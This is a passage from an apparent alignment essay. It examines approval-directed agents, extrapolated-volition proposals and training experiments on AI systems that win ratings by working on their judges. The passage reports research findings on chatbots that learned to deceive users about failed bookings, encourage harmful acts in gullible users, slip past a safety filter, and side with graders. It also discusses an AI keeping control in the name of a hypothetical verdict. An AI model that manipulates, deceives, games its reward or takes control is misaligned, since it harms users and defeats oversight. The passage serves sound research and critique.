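### Hibbard's simulated voters

Hibbard develops a related fix in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He first considers an AI that chooses between possible futures by asking the people in each one how they like it. Such an AI could operate on people's brains to make their answers more favorable. So he proposes that people rate the futures as they are at the start, before the AI can change them. Because there are far too many futures for real people to look at, the AI consults models of those people.

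The design has two stages. In the first, many separate assistants each talk with one person, while another system watches all of these conversations and learns a model of the human world. That system takes no actions. The assistants don't communicate with each other, so none of them learns enough about society to manipulate it. In the second stage, an AI that does act uses the model to predict where its options lead. It shows each future as an interactive simulation to a modelled version of every present person, who looks around and gives it a rating from 0 to 1. For N people, the score of a future h is

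(1/N) · Σ_d f(A_d(h, θ_d,0))

where θ_d,0 is person d's present state of mind and the curve f adds the extra weight that Hibbard gives to raising low ratings. The future version of each person appears inside h, where the present version can look at them, but gets no vote.

The present voters see simulations of the future rather than living in it. Hibbard admits that this is less accurate than experience, but he expects most people to recognise a catastrophe when they see one. Manipulation could be harder to recognise. Each simulation covers only a short interval at the end of a possible history, so voters who see people sincerely admiring the AI might not be able to tell how they came to admire it. The AI does add up the scores of successive moments, so the voters would also see the manipulation as it happened, but they would have to know what to look for.

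Hibbard's AI periodically relearns people's values, but under his equations it plans as though it will keep serving their current ones, like the third agent in the rocks-and-diamonds table. The design requires watching an enormous number of people very closely, which Hibbard calls "very intrusive". He hopes people would agree to it in exchange for having their values count.

### When the stand-in for the judge is wrong

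All of these proposals replace the human judge with a learned substitute, and Byrnes explains why they have to. A person going about their day considers several plans a second, and an AI doing important work might need billions or trillions of ratings, too many for people to provide. The AI's plans would also be expressed in terms of its own model of the world, which people may be unable to read.

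A stand-in that is nearly always right can still be a poor guide, because the AI looks for whatever the stand-in rates highest. In a made-up example, the AI considers a million plans, of which 20 deserve the top rating. The stand-in gives the top rating to all 20, but also to one in 10,000 of the rest, or about 100 plans. If the AI picks one of the top-rated plans at random, it picks a bad one about five times out of six. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to fool anyone. The AI no longer has any reason to change the real judge, but it may still choose a plan that harms or deceives them because the stand-in rated that plan too highly.

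This raises some doubt about the crater argument, because how gracefully an approval-directed agent fails depends on how widely it searches. A rough idea of what people approve of is probably enough for an AI that chooses between a handful of ordinary actions, but an AI that searches through millions of strange ones will keep finding cases where that idea is wrong.

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposes making the search approval-directed as well. Hugh wouldn't want Arthur to search for actions that Hugh mistakenly rates highly, so Arthur shouldn't do it. *My confusions with Paul's agenda* gives the example of an agent that is asked to buy you a plane ticket to Austin and bases even its decision about how much computing power to use on what it thinks you would approve of. This might prevent Arthur from deliberately exploiting Hugh's mistakes, but Arthur then needs a stand-in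 for Hugh that can rate steps of reasoning, which seems harder to learn than one that rates plane tickets.

The AI could also be designed to keep improving its stand-in. Everitt and colleagues study agents that treat feedback as evidence about what the user really wants. Under the paper's assumptions, these agents gain nothing from biasing the evidence and have an incentive only to gather more of it. That incentive could still lead an agent to forcibly interrogate someone to find out their preferences. An agent might also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative because its designers gave it a mistaken theory of how feedback relates to wishes. The designers have to supply this theory because the agent never observes the user's true wishes and so can't test the theory against them.

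### Plans that the judge cannot follow

The second problem would remain even if the stand-in were perfect. Byrnes imagines an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology and deciding whether to try "exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a made-up phrase. The present supervisor has no idea what that means, so an accurate copy wouldn't either. Christiano accepts that Arthur's decisions are limited by the weaker of Arthur and Hugh, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good.

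Waiting twenty years would let people see whether the plan had worked. Present-judge approval removes the AI's reason to spend those years changing people's minds, but it also gives up that hindsight, which is a serious loss for a safety plan that nobody can fully check. Demski asks how such an AI could compete with systems that do plan ahead, but leaves the question open.

Christiano's solution is to make the judge more capable as the AI improves. In *Act based agents*, he argues that users don't have to be as clever as their AIs, only "within striking distance". It might be fine for a person, helped by other AIs they already trust, to take several days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds. His research programme, iterated distillation and amplification, repeats this step. A person with AI helpers oversees the training of a better AI, and copies of that AI become the helpers for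 the next round. He meant the approach to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than today. Byrnes has never believed the method would work well, and expects any AIs it produces to be too weak to affect whether someone else builds a dangerous one.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay proposes rewarding the AI for explaining its ideas until the simulated judge could rerun the experiments. If an unfamiliar phrase in the plan stands for something real, the AI must have built the idea from simpler ones that it can teach. If it can't explain the idea, the judge is right to reject the plan. This sounds sensible for physics, where experiments can settle the matter. It is riskier for strategy or ethics, because the AI would be teaching the judge whose approval it needs, and could again shape that judge's views.

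### Does the goal come back?

Choosing the action with the highest rating is still maximising something, and some people doubt that an approval-directed agent would behave differently from one with a goal. IssaRice collects several of these doubts in *Possibility of act-based agents*. One is that Arthur would try to trick Hugh into giving high ratings. But as the ten-day example shows, Arthur gains nothing today by making Hugh more generous tomorrow. He may still take an action that Hugh overrates, which is the problem of the faulty stand-in again.

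The protection also depends on what counts as one action. If Arthur chooses each small step separately, he can carry out a long scheme against Hugh only if Hugh would approve of every step. If "help me stay in control" counts as a single action, as IssaRice says it sometimes does for Christiano, Arthur can do a lot of planning within that action that isn't rated separately.

Another doubt is that, because people pursue goals, predicting Hugh accurately may involve running something that pursues goals, and that part of Arthur could eventually come to dominate the rest. Christiano thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour on the inside. He hopes Arthur will also choose his internal calculations by what Hugh would approve of. Arthur can't choose every calculation this way, because working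 out what Hugh would approve of takes calculations too, and at some level a program just follows its instructions. Christiano replies that the same is true of goal-directed systems.

If developers train an AI by simply searching for systems that win approval in tests, they have little control over what those systems aim for. Christiano compares this to evolution, which selected people for having children without making them reliably want as many as possible. Training an AI on approval therefore doesn't guarantee an approval-directed agent, and could instead produce an AI that wants to collect approval.

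### Pride as a working example

Byrnes rejects Christiano's methods but thinks the idea behind them can work, because something like it already happens in people. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* gives the example of Alex, who could trick his idol Hugh into thinking him honest. As soon as Alex thinks of the trick, he imagines Hugh finding out and being appalled, so the plan feels bad and Alex drops it. In the earlier notation, Alex rates the plan by A(p, θ_0), with the imagined Hugh as the stand-in.

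Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive that he calls Approval Reward. On his theory, the brain produces a small burst of pleasure when you imagine someone you admire feeling good about you, so the pleasure comes while you are considering a plan, before anyone finds out what you did. Byrnes thinks this grows over a lifetime into pride in being a certain kind of person. The person you admire doesn't have to exist. People try to live up to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they can't manipulate a cartoon character into liking them.

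The theory about the brain is Byrnes's own hypothesis, but the behaviour is familiar. Byrnes doesn't claim that the behaviour is reliable. Alex might still trick Hugh if he had other strong reasons to, and he acts on his beliefs about Hugh, which may be false. The same drive also makes people want real admiration from real people, which can lead to status-seeking and deceit.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks whether pride would survive in an AI with enormous power. He is pessimistic because when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, and a superintelligence might be so sure of getting away with a lie that it would never picture this. He is optimistic because he hates being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't mind, and he hardly minds annoying people in public when he is confident that he is right. So he seems to care about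 being honest and correct more than about what others think of him. Byrnes concludes that motives like this can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way.

### Seeming honest and being honest

The right way is hard to arrange. Byrnes describes two routes by which someone might come to take pride in, say, knowing about wine. In the "person-first" route, people they admire think that wine expertise is wonderful. In the "desire-first" route, they start out loving wine, come to admire others who love it too, and end up proud of being that sort of person.

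On the person-first route, developers could choose whom the AI admires, but they would have much less control over which of that person's preferences it picked up. Suppose the AI admires Hugh. Some of the times Hugh approves of it will involve honesty, but all of them will involve Hugh expressing approval, so "coming across well to Hugh" fits the AI's experience better than "being honest". Demski's bridge-building example has the same problem.

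Another reason to expect the wrong lesson, Byrnes argues, is that "coming across as honest" is probably easier to learn than honesty. The AI is constantly learning to predict what will happen next, and how honest it seems affects Hugh's next reaction, but whether it is honest may make no visible difference for a long time, if ever. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to end up with an ordinary desire for status, willing to lie and cheat for approval. In principle, developers could stop that part of the training after the AI had learned to win approval honestly and before it discovered other ways to win it, but he doubts that it would learn them in that order.

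He prefers the desire-first route. An AI that hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to admire people who work out the truth and share it, and then take pride in doing so itself. He isn't sure how this works even in people, and he calls the plan "crazy and convoluted". It would make the AI's honesty depend much less on approval, because that honesty would start from the AI's own curiosity.

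He also wants to move away from approval because even an AI that sincerely took pride in being helpful could be sycophantic. Most people don't think it is helpful or kind to keep pressing a point after the other person wants to drop it. Letting people as they are now judge the plan doesn't fix this, since they may prefer an assistant that backs down.

### Who corrects the imagined judge?

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, raised a different objection in the discussion of Byrnes's March essay. If the approval an AI imagines diverges from what is actually good, Dai said, "there is no feedback loop to correct it". When Alex gets something wrong, the Hugh he imagines will keep approving, whereas real people can complain.

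Dai also questioned how much the human example proves. He couldn't think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was mainly motivated by the imagined approval of historical or fictional characters. People in those fields seemed to want approval from living people. He wondered whether brilliant people such as John von Neumann go into mathematics because others can check their work there. If so, humans also haven't solved the problem of plans that the judge can't follow. Some people may do good partly because their intelligence is limited. If developers limited an AI in the same way to keep it safe, someone else could copy the design and remove the limit.

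Byrnes replied that it doesn't matter what most people do. If a few people sometimes stick to their standards even when they are sure the people they care about most will despise them for it, then a mind can work that way, and he can try to find out how. This is a fair answer to the doubt about the human example, but it doesn't explain how an imagined judge that had gone wrong would be corrected.

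Byrnes's July essay presents that problem as a dilemma. If the AI keeps adjusting its sense of good and bad to new feedback, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps after some new technology has changed the world, in which the feedback no longer tracks what people meant. If it stops adjusting at some point, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and its old reactions will gradually lose their original meaning. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept but leans towards continued feedback, which is how people already live.

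If the AI keeps getting feedback, its plans are again judged with input from people it can influence. The third agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid suggests a partial solution. It accepts corrections but never plans around them, so it has no motive to steer them. However, if the AI's ordinary work has already misled the people giving the corrections, even by accident, they will pass the mistake on to the imagined judge. The AI also learns more about what impresses people from each round of real feedback, and it may learn this more readily than honesty.

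## Aiming at what people would endorse under ideal conditions

People today may not understand a clever plan well enough to judge it, and by the time they do, the plan may have changed them. Some researchers would therefore judge a plan by whether we would approve of it if we were better informed and had much longer to think. In the earlier notation, the AI would aim at idealised approval, A(p, θ*).

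In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) illustrates the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him, and most of us would say that he really wants box B. We are predicting what Fred would choose if he knew one more fact.

Working out what Fred would endorse under ideal conditions is harder if the question is what a superintelligence should do, because Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. To answer, he would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. By then he might have changed so much that today's Fred wouldn't recognise him.

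### Who the hypothetical judges are

Yudkowsky's proposal makes everyone alive the judge. The AI would model people's minds and work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. Roughly, it would predict your opinions if you had new knowledge, a year to think and fifty years to mature. It would then look for wishes that cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated selves hold them firmly and few oppose them. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should stop safely instead of guessing.

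Yudkowsky treats what people would endorse under ideal conditions as a fact about them, which the AI estimates like any other fact, to keep the AI from influencing the answer. He meant the arrangement to be temporary, and extrapolated humanity would first decide what should replace it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Designers specify a process for finding out what is good, and the AI carries it out. Coherent extrapolated volition is one such process. Bostrom also considers telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and letting it work out what that means. That version has no human judge, so the AI gains nothing by changing people's minds, but people also have no say if it reasons badly.

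In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) sketch a version that stays closer to real people. Their report, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is mostly about getting an AI to say truthfully what it knows, even when its actions would fool every camera. In an appendix, they consider what people could do with an AI that answered honestly, but only about things they can understand.

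You could ask such an AI whether you will have eaten by this time tomorrow, or whether anyone will have hurt you. That isn't enough to judge the far future, but it is enough to choose someone to judge it for you. From all the possible tomorrows that the AI is considering, you pick the person you would most like to delegate to, usually yourself after a good day. That person picks a delegate in turn, and so on:

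you → H₁ → H₂ → … → H_limit

The AI predicts the whole chain in advance and takes the action that H_limit would like best. The judges are therefore possible future people, living in conditions that each previous delegate found acceptable. To keep the AI's influence out of the evaluation, the report separates the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it. Making everyone in some future easy to please doesn't raise that future's score, because someone from a different possible future rates it.

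Small errors could build up along the chain. To use an invented figure, if each daily handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going subtly wrong, a twenty-year chain has a slightly less than even chance of staying sound. Christiano and his co-authors reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since everyone relies on today's self to produce a sensible self tomorrow. That seems fair, although in ordinary life nobody predicts the whole chain in advance and acts on its last link.

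### Why brainwashing stops paying

Suppose 30% of readers would still approve of the safety plan with a hidden flaw after twenty years, but all of them would if the AI manipulated them in the meantime. Under eventual approval, the manipulation raises the plan's score from 0.3 to 1. The plan scores 0 under idealised approval, whether or not the AI manipulates the real readers, because a well-informed reader with plenty of time would find the flaw and reject the plan, and would also object to the manipulation.

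This works as long as θ* stays fixed. If the AI extrapolates from people as they were before it acted, it can't change the starting point. But Yudkowsky expects the verdict to change as humanity grows up and makes new decisions. The AI would then have to extrapolate again from people who had been living with it, and could gain by having shaped them. Yudkowsky noticed a related difficulty. The verdict depends on predictions about a future that it also helps shape, and he was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite loop.

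An AI with a fixed θ* may also change real people as a side effect, as with Carroll and colleagues' "privileged reward".

### Sliding back to what people say later

Nobody can observe a hypothetical verdict, so the AI has to estimate it. Some of the best evidence is what real people say once they have had time to think, and a lot depends on how the AI uses it. Compare two goals:

- maximise the expected value of A(p, θ*), given everything the AI knows
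- maximise g(what people say at time T)

Here g is a formula that turns people's later statements into an estimate of the idealised verdict. Like the agents in Everitt and colleagues' work that treat feedback as evidence, an AI with the first goal has no reason to manipulate what people say. An AI with the second goal is rewarded for people's statements however they came about, so it is actually pursuing eventual approval.

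Developers could easily end up with the second goal, because they need something to check the AI against. They might reward it when its estimates match the conclusions that thoughtful people reach a year later. The AI can then earn more reward by estimating better or by steering those people towards its predictions. As with Demski's bridges, "what people would endorse" and "what people later said they endorsed" could fit the training data equally well.

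*Eliciting latent knowledge* discusses the same temptation. Its AI is supposed to gain resources and influence for future people to use, and those people are better placed to judge whether it succeeded. But it may be much easier to make them happy with the result than to earn money in a competitive economy. Separating the evaluators from the people in the evaluated world is meant to solve this. The separation holds only while the AI predicts what the evaluators would say, because only one future will happen and the people living in it are the only ones anyone can actually ask.

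### Who decides what counts as ideal?

"Knowing more and thinking longer" leaves many details open, and whoever settles them can affect the verdict. The designers have to decide, for example, how far to extrapolate, whether a firm wish held by 10% of people can block a vague preference held by 60%, and whose minds to include. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees.

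He admits that the programmers' choices could have a huge effect, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different end points, each of which looks best by its own standard. He tries to limit the programmers' power by letting them try perhaps three procedures in total if the first fails, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Trying many more to get a result they like would be gerrymandering. But the number of bits doesn't measure how much is at stake, and a choice between three very different futures is still enormous power.

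He also would not let the programmers write in a list of rights. He worries that 80% of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and vote to disenfranchise the rest. He calls this a real possibility, but sees no way to rule it out without the programmers, in effect, taking over the world. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no.

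If the idealised people chose the conditions themselves, they would readily approve a procedure that had turned them into its admirers. Yudkowsky answers that the extrapolation has to start from your present self and go in steps. You can ask what you would mean by "wiser" if you knew more, and then what that wiser self would mean by it. This gives present people some control over the direction, but less over each later step.

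### What the judge gets to see

A hypothetical judge still has to learn about the plan. If the AI chooses what the judge sees, it has the same reason to mislead a simulated judge as a real one. It might not need to lie, since it could simulate the judge's response to thousands of accurate presentations and keep the one that wins the most approval.

Outside influence can also change the judge's views. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of a brilliant marketer who chooses a ten-second advert to make you love paperclips. Five years later, you sincerely decide to devote your life to making them. You can't find anything wrong with your reasoning, and an AI that follows your considered views will help you.

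The report's suggested defence is for the AI to go by what most of the people you could have become think, which doesn't require anyone to detect the manipulation. Before seeing the advert, you would have been indifferent between it and many others. Suppose there were a thousand adverts, each leading to a different version of you, and 999 of those versions think a world full of paperclips is a bad outcome. The AI should then discount the one who happened to see the advert the marketer chose.

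But unusual conclusions can also have good causes. In another of the report's examples, people slowly lose their minds in any atmosphere that differs slightly from the normal one. Only one of the atmospheres the AI could imagine keeps them sane, so averaging would favour the views of people who have gone mad. The report would make an exception for conditions that resemble those people are adapted to. It doesn't simply trust whatever would have happened by default, because the default may include somebody else's manipulation. The report describes all this as a best guess and expects many complications, including whether an AI can answer so many questions about what would have happened under other conditions.

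### Two routes to different verdicts

Even with an honest AI and no advertisers, people may reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they learn things. Suppose Nadia has to decide whether an AI may overrule patients who are about to make a serious medical mistake. She is undecided and plans to study what such mistakes do to patients and their families, which counts in favour of overruling, and the history of officials who overruled people for their own good, which counts against it.

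Like most of us, Nadia reads new material in light of what she already thinks. Suppose we score her view, with a positive score meaning she would allow the AI to overrule patients. A lesson moves her score 2 points if it doesn't conflict with her current view, but only 1 point if it does.

| Order of study | Start | After the first lesson | After the second lesson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
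| Patients, then history | 0 | +2 | +1 | Allow |
| History, then patients | 0 | −2 | −1 | Forbid |

Both Nadias end up with the same information after the same amount of study but reach different conclusions, so "what Nadia would think if she knew more" has two answers. An AI that wants permission, and can choose the order in which she learns the information, will start with the patients.

One could call Nadia's habit a bias and remove it from the idealised version of her, which in this example would leave her where she started, at 0. In general, it is hard to say how much of this habit is bias, because earlier experiences also shape what people come to care about. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, will eventually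 go blank. Enough education might replace the hunter-gatherer's wishes instead of refining them.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread", and he would leave the question open where extrapolations diverge. He would also require much more agreement before the AI makes something happen than before it prevents something. If our distant future selves had an 80% chance of adoring cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. This seems sensible for Nadia, whose patients would keep their right to choose. But if extrapolations diverge on most important questions, as they do on hers, an AI with this goal will have little to do. Yudkowsky also had second thoughts about the rules on agreement before he published the essay.

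### Acting on a verdict that nobody has given

Aiming for idealised approval gives an AI less reason to brainwash people, but it may still give it a reason to take control. If the AI is confident that wiser people would approve of its plan, actual people's objections count only as evidence about what those wiser people would think, and perhaps as an obstacle.

Yudkowsky sees this danger when one human acts on another's behalf. He says a helpful person shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and he wouldn't trust a politician who claimed to follow someone's true wishes while that person protested. He thinks different rules apply to a superintelligence, because warning someone about a disastrous wish and then granting it is hardly better than murder. Under his plan, the programmers may switch the AI off at any time before a final decision to let it run, but after that they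 have no special role.

He is reluctant to give present people a full veto because good changes can also horrify them. Many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, including by some of its moral progress. The Last Judge could likewise reject a good future, and could presumably also approve a bad one that looked attractive. An AI that kept control on these terms would meet the definition of takeover used here, even though people had chosen to let it keep control.

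*Eliciting latent knowledge* would have the AI leave most big decisions to people. The AI would keep them safe, gather resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to work out what they want. This is easier for the AI because it doesn't need to predict the final verdict in detail. It only needs to predict that future people will be unhappy if they end up powerless. But the AI might hold a great deal of power while it waits, and people would be relying on its goal to make it hand that power over.

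### Can anyone give an AI this goal?

All of this assumes that developers can make an AI care about a hypothetical verdict. Byrnes doesn't know how to do that for a ruthless brain-like AGI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes the reward function as a slot in the source code that programmers can fill however they like. But whatever they put there has to produce a reward while the AI is learning, and a program can't detect what an idealised humanity would have said the way it can immediately detect a button press. This is probably why Byrnes is more hopeful about simpler targets.

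Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that his essay described what he wanted an AI to do, not how to make it do so, and that a designer's intentions are irrelevant without a solution to that technical problem. He considered choosing a good goal easier than making an AI pursue it.

Language models have since made part of the problem look easier. In a 2024 interview with Carlsmith, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that GPT-4 seems to understand human values and can explain why nobody should turn the galaxy into paperclips. Such a model can also discuss what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was. Developers can therefore use the phrase "what people would endorse on reflection" and rely on the model to understand it, without having to define it in code.

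This answers the worry that the idea is too complicated for an AI to grasp, but the dispute over smiling faces showed that an AI can understand what people mean without aiming at it. Training still has to connect the idea to what the model does. Developers can do some of this for current models with written instructions and examples, which the models often follow. But Byrnes's objection is about brain-like AGI, so evidence from language models does little to answer it.

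At least one developer already uses a modest form of the idea. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether users would, on reflection, endorse relying on it. Someone who just wants working code may be happy to depend on Claude for it, but someone trying to learn programming may not be. Anthropic also wants Claude's ethics to stay grounded in values and kinds of reflection that deep strands of the human ethical tradition would recognise and endorse.

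Neither is a request for Claude to maximise a hypothetical verdict. The constitution also gives human oversight priority over Claude's broader ethical judgement during the current period of AI development. If Claude became convinced that a wiser humanity would want it to resist correction, Anthropic would still want it to accept correction from the people who exist.

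## Training experiments in which models learn to work on their judges

An AI with a reason to influence its judges may never do so, because training may not teach it how. Researchers first looked for this behaviour in recommender systems. In simulations by Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), systems that sought good feedback shifted the preferences of their simulated users. A chatbot can affect people in more ways than a recommender, since it can also argue, reassure and lie.

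### A chatbot that works for good ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate the replies. In each round, they collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, trained the chatbot towards the good ones and away from the bad ones, and repeated the process with the new version. The conversations started from 128,000 invented situations in four settings.

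| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encouragement | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: the ticket tool fails where the user can't see it | No mention of an error | To say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
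| Politics: the user's question gives away their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all settings, though it gave some bad advice and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the training could only reinforce replies that the chatbot happened to produce, and the highest-rated replies often went against its safety training. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problem.

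The booking results are a good argument for waiting. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport, so a rating given after the trip would punish it. (Experiments with hindsight feedback, which come next, try something similar.)

The advice setting supports the opposite conclusion. The chatbot's first message affects what the user does, and whether the user then has a good or bad time affects how they rate the rest of the conversation. By nudging users to act, the chatbot changes the people who will judge it. This is a small version of eventual approval, A(p, θ_T(p)), with a delay of one turn instead of twenty years.

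These experiments don't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. The researchers decided what the simulated users would like, and they made the harmful choice in the advice setting turn out well, which they admit is unrealistic. They tested whether training would lead models to find a weakness in the judges if one existed, and it did in all four settings. Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead real human evaluators, but much less was at stake.

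### Finding the users who can be swayed

Most people presumably wouldn't approve of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. The first kind still rewarded such encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The second kind made their own decisions and rewarded sound advice.

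Even when only 2% of users were of the first kind, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and to advise everyone else properly. The results also held when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, so the chatbot could use other clues.

A chatbot that had to treat everyone alike would get the best ratings overall by giving sound advice, because 98 of every 100 users would reward it. But the formula that Shapira and colleagues analyse, in which training makes an answer more likely the higher its reward, applies to each prompt separately. If the prompt reveals which kind of user is talking, good ratings from the 98 don't affect which answer earns the most reward from the other two. In real training, what a model learns from one prompt also affects its answers to others, but the chatbot in this experiment still learned to treat the two groups differently.

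Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about its judges. Such information can change a model's answers even without training on user ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions that called for some disagreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, so some of the effect doesn't depend on having information about the current user.

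### Safeguards that taught subtler tricks

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, which didn't help much even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data.

The other safeguard was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried giving this model a general instruction, a list of principles, or a harm scale from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed. They also tried using the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best.

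In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. If they gave up on the trip, it never had to mention the error. Later feedback would probably have caught the false claims, since travellers eventually find out about a missing ticket, but it might miss this tactic, since they may never find out why the chatbot brought up the weather.

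In the therapy and politics settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful because it learned from borderline cases that the filter let through.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reliably reveal the problem. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users could be swayed, there was no difference. Adding safety training improved the scores without making the chatbot much safer in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on these benchmarks could easily conclude that the safeguard had worked.

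The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and quite often planned to manipulate people for their own benefit. In rare cases, it gave openly harmful motives. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answers, and Williams and colleagues don't treat it as proof of intent. Definitions of manipulation draw on incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and the experiment shows intent much less clearly than the other three.

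### How training magnifies a small lean

The simulated users had strong and convenient weaknesses. Real raters may lean towards agreement only slightly, so it matters how much training magnifies a lean. Shapira and colleagues prove an exact formula for this in an idealised case. Take one prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Let p be the chance that the model endorses the belief before training. The chance then changes by

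p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over replies that endorse the belief, m₀ is the same average over replies that correct it, and Z is the average over all replies. As before, r is the reward and β is how strongly training favors replies with higher reward. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose every endorsement scores 1, every correction scores 0, and β is 1 (all numbers in these examples are invented). A model that endorsed the belief 20% of the time will do so about 40% of the time after training. A model that endorsed it 1% of the time will rise only to 2.7%, because p(1 − p) is tiny when the model is nearly certain of its answer. But repeating the same training five times, each time starting from the latest version, takes the second model to 60%. This may partly explain why Williams and colleagues' chatbot went wrong so quickly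 from such a good start, although their training method only roughly resembles the formula.

Under light training, sycophancy grows if endorsements score higher than corrections on average, and shrinks if they score lower. Under stronger training, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose a model endorses the belief in half its replies and corrects it in the rest. Every correction scores 1, while nine in ten endorsements score 0 and the tenth scores 5, for an average of 0.5. With β = 0.1, endorsements fall from 50% to 49% of replies. With β = 1, they rise to 85%, because the rare endorsements that score 5 now count for more than all other replies combined. A developer who checked only average scores, or only the effects of light training, would expect endorsements to fall.

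The theorems also show that the reward depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an endorsement to a correction, so the strength of a preference matters as well as how common it is. If raters slightly prefer the endorsement (60% to 40%) in nine comparisons out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the reward will lean towards correction. This result holds exactly only if the reward model can represent the raters' preferences perfectly. If it can't, the raters' lean has to be larger than a bound that depends on the reward model's errors. Both results concern gentle training and assume unlimited rating data. The whole analysis also assumes that training reaches its mathematical optimum, which real training only approximates.

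Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for endorsing false beliefs, just large enough to stop endorsement from becoming more common. In the first example, the penalty would be 1 point, which cancels the lean. They haven't tested it in training, and it needs a detector that recognises agreement even when a reply only implies it. A model trained to score well might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, much as the booking chatbot got around its filter.

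How much real raters favor validating answers is disputed. In three collections of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often raters preferred the more validating answer, minus how often they preferred the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. Much of this preference came from cases in which the user was right. But when users made an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries.

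These figures are evidence against the idea that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer it. They fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favour sycophancy on only a minority of the prompts tested. A model that can tell which topic or rater it has can still exploit a bias limited to certain topics or raters.

A bias toward agreement can remain when software replaces human judges. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an automated judge. Some of the judge's instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and others played it down. Emphasising the value led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing it down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had searched for values likely to cause it. Values picked at random shifted agreement in both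 directions.

### Siding with the grader

A reward-seeking model wins approval by siding with its grader rather than changing the grader. In the experiment about broken promises, OpenAI's o3 sided with its grader much more late in training than early on.

Højmark and colleagues trained the model to believe that the grader or some other party had certain preferences, using roughly 4,600 invented documents for each belief, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt also works sometimes. When a late version of o3 was asked for an odd number, it noticed a stray line saying that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4. But a model may suspect that such a prompt is a test and give whatever answer it thinks the testers want, as GPT-5.5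 did in one case when it sided with the user.

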